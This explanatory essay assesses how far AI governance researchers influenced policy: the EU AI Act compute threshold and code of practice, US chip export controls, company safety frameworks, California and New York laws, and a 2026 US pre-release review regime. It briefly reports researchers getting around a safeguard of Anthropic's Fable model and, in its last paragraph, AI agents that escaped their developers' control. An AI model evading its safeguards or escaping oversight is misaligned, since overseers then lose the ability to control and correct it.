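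GovAI's paper doesn't explain the final number, which is a tenth of the one it suggested. The final threshold of 10^25 FLOP immediately covered GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini, while 10^26 would have covered no known model until February 2025. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called even the lower threshold too high because only a few models exceeded it.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* later explained that the threshold captures the most advanced models, but not why the negotiators changed the number in those ten days. The most detailed research on the subject, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), was published the following May, too late to influence them. Researchers probably helped to put a compute threshold into the Act, but there is no good evidence that they chose the number.

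### Writing the EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. To comply, developers need to know which risks to test for, how often to test, and whether someone outside the company has to check the results. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice answers such questions. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it using comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, governments and academics.

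Anderljung was a vice-chair for the code's part on systemic risk, according to GovAI. This is stronger evidence of influence than GovAI has for the compute threshold, because one of its researchers helped to write the text. LawAI reports that its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on legal questions about the code.

The finished code appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires companies that sign it to write a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each of their most capable models, and in many cases have outsiders evaluate those models. GovAI's researchers had recommended these measures for years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

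The code is voluntary, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that companies can use the code to show they comply with the Act. The AI Office can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. So a sentence the chairs wrote can have consequences for a company, even though no parliament voted on it.

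Anderljung's contribution is harder to identify. He was one of thirteen people who had to reconcile the views of a thousand participants, and some of the companies had already adopted safety frameworks. The Commission also kept several of the most important decisions from the chairs, who could not change the compute threshold, set fines or decide how the AI Office would enforce the law. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worries that the Act could become a "paper tiger" because its rules are unclear and the authorities lack the capacity to enforce them, which would limit the effect of even a well-written code.

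### Chip exports

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines used to make advanced chips, to China. It intended to refuse most applications. Two and a half years earlier, CSET's Saif Khan and Alexander Mann had explained how export controls like these could make advanced AI much more expensive for China.

The resemblance is close but not complete. CSET's researchers had wanted the United States to act with its allies, but it acted first and later persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their chipmaking machines. Another early CSET paper had argued for keeping China dependent on foreign chips, but the new rule cut China off from the best ones. The Trump administration had been pressing the Dutch government to stop sales of ASML's most advanced machines before Khan and Mann published their report,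 so officials already knew that a few suppliers gave them power over China.

Officials have said little in public about which research they used. Khan's recollections show that CSET had ideas ready when officials needed them, but not that a particular rule came from those ideas. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau in 2022, gave the keynote at CSET's spring symposium in 2025 and joined its advisory board that October. He evidently respects CSET, but he may have formed that opinion after the rule was written.

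The best argument for CSET's influence is how many of its people went into government. Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra all left for the White House in 2021. Buchanan had run CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, and Chhabra became the National Security Council's senior director for technology. It would be surprising if none of them had used what they learned at CSET. The evidence is circumstantial, but the research probably helped officials see chips as a way to limit China's AI and work out which products to control.

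### What companies changed

The clearest case of research changing a company's policy involves METR. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company. Anthropic said at the time that METR, then called ARC Evals, had originated the approach and had helped it design tests for models that can act on their own. The company's acknowledgment is much stronger evidence of influence than a researcher's own claim would be.

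The idea of safety frameworks, which a small nonprofit had proposed, then spread to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. By the end of September 2025, the EU's code and a Californian law both called for them. The proposal had become a legal requirement in about two years, although many other people had worked on it by then.

GovAI has less evidence that its research has changed what companies do. Its annual report for 2025 doesn't name any passage in a safety framework that a company changed because of its researchers' comments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause of the kind the researchers criticised, which lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's release. If OpenAI deleted the clause and cited the criticism, that would be evidence of GovAI's influence.

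OpenAI's external red teaming and first system cards came from its own policy researchers, so they say little about whether companies listen to outsiders.

### When researchers become officials

Researchers can affect policy as advisers even if their papers don't, and many people from this field have gone into government. Jade Leung, for example, went from GovAI to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. People who left GovAI's programmes in 2025 went to the US Senate and the AI Security Institute, among other places.

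The best-documented results come from Matheny's career. He left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, and his White House colleague Jeff Alstott also moved there. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played an important part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, and RAND's spokesman confirmed that its staff, including Alstott, had helped write it. The order required developers to tell the government about models above its compute threshold, which was considerably less than the licensing plan Alstott had circulated in April 2023.

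Most career moves lack this kind of evidence. Suppose a GovAI fellow joins a ministry, and a year later the ministry proposes that AI companies should report accidents. She may have persuaded her colleagues, or the ministry may have hired her because it had already decided to require reports and needed someone who understood them. If she had turned the job down, another applicant with similar views might have written much the same proposal.

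Officials also have to follow their ministers' instructions. A researcher who spent years arguing for licences might join the government and have to defend its decision not to introduce them. Some of the most capable people would have entered government without a fellowship, so their institute can't take full credit for any changes they make.

Leung's job title shows only that she had the opportunity to influence her institute. Particular decisions would be better evidence. If the institute began testing for a danger soon after she arrived, and colleagues said she had argued for it against opposition, that would be good evidence of her influence. It still wouldn't show how much she owed to her years at GovAI, and how much to OpenAI or her own judgement.

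### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Researchers who favoured compute thresholds had already admitted this weakness.

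Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by academics from Stanford and Berkeley and the head of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and outside checks. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had already introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements for large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which he said drew on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September.

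The evidence for SB 53 meets the standard better than anything at the federal level, because there is an earlier text, a later one, and an explanation from the person who changed it. Much of the credit belongs to university researchers, not to GovAI or CSET. The governor had asked for their advice, an advantage few researchers have. They also helped to pass a weaker law, which doesn't require outside audits or require developers to be able to shut a model down.

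SB 53 kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold, even though Newsom had objected to regulating models by their size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the threshold an emerging standard and cites Anderljung, Heim and others for the general approach. By then, Biden's executive order, which had done the most to establish the threshold, was no longer in force.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits from 2028. Researchers had recommended incident reports and audits, but so had campaign groups such as Encode, which makes their effects hard to separate. Legislators probably needed both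 the researchers' ideas and the campaigners' pressure.

### The reversal in Washington

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the policy that followed as deregulatory and "innovation first". The administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. In December, Trump signed another order in an attempt to override state AI laws he considered too restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*.

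The rules that researchers had helped to write for developers therefore disappeared, but the Trump administration still welcomed research on competition with China. CSET's Owen Daniels told the BBC that parts of the Action Plan were promising and matched recommendations he and his colleagues had made to the government. Trump also kept export controls on chips, though he let Nvidia sell China some chips that Biden had not allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider move from AI safety to AI security, for example from making models behave well to protecting them from attackers.

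The administration's position changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials briefly considered licences, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Under an early draft of a new order, the government would reportedly have asked developers for access to their models up to 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he worried about competition with China.

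Trump signed a milder version of the order on 2 June. It allowed developers to volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licences. Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without a law to support it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that used export control law to require licences before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions,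 according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Other companies could see what had happened to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. It received approval for a general release in July. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret.

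### Is this what researchers asked for?

Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps gave the president control over which frontier models the public can use and when. The centre is liberal, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

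By 2026, a model could break into important software. The government now sees some of the most capable models before the public does, and has shown that it can withdraw one. In one respect, this is the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues thought might one day be justified by evidence of large-scale danger.

The way it does this is very different.

| | What researchers proposed in 2023 | What the US government did in 2026 |
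|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New powers for a regulator | A voluntary framework, backed in practice by export controls |
| Which models | Those above a stated threshold, such as an amount of compute | Those that meet classified thresholds |
| Who sets the standards | Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups | A group in government led by the National Security Agency |
| When officials act | During development, before release and after it | Up to 30 days before release, though they stopped Fable after release |
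| What developers can learn | Published safety standards | Whatever officials tell them |

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but argues that a company can prepare for a review only if it knows the criteria and the deadline. Without such rules, she says, a company's best protection is a good relationship with the White House. American export rules have long specified the exact strength of encryption that requires a licence, while the government has kept its methods of assessing it secret. De Mooy thinks officials could do the same for AI, for instance by publishing the hacking abilities that lead to a review.

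Anthropic's relationship with the administration was terrible. The Defense Department had been trying to designate it a "supply chain risk" since February, which raised the question of whether officials would have treated another company the same way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts after the fact. The people who proposed licences in 2023 had worried mainly about regulators becoming too friendly with large companies, and less about a government using its power against a company it disliked.

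The arrangement is closer to the supervision that GovAI's Peter Wills recommended, because American officials now have considerable discretion. But a bank supervisor's powers come from a law, and a bank that thinks she has abused them can usually go to court. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order built the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The Commerce Department then used compulsion without that framework.

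There is little sign that research caused any of this. Officials acted because of what Mythos could do and what Amazon's researchers had found, and they used an existing law. Years of papers and the 2024 agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave a federal agency early access to their models may have made it seem more normal for a government to inspect a model before release. But officials who had read none of the papers might well have reacted the same way to a model that could break into their government's computers.

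Researchers and their allies are still asking for much of what they wanted before. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, has called for a federal law requiring published safety frameworks and independent audits. At a discussion of AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. He wanted the law to require companies to report serious incidents and to give the government the power to investigate them.
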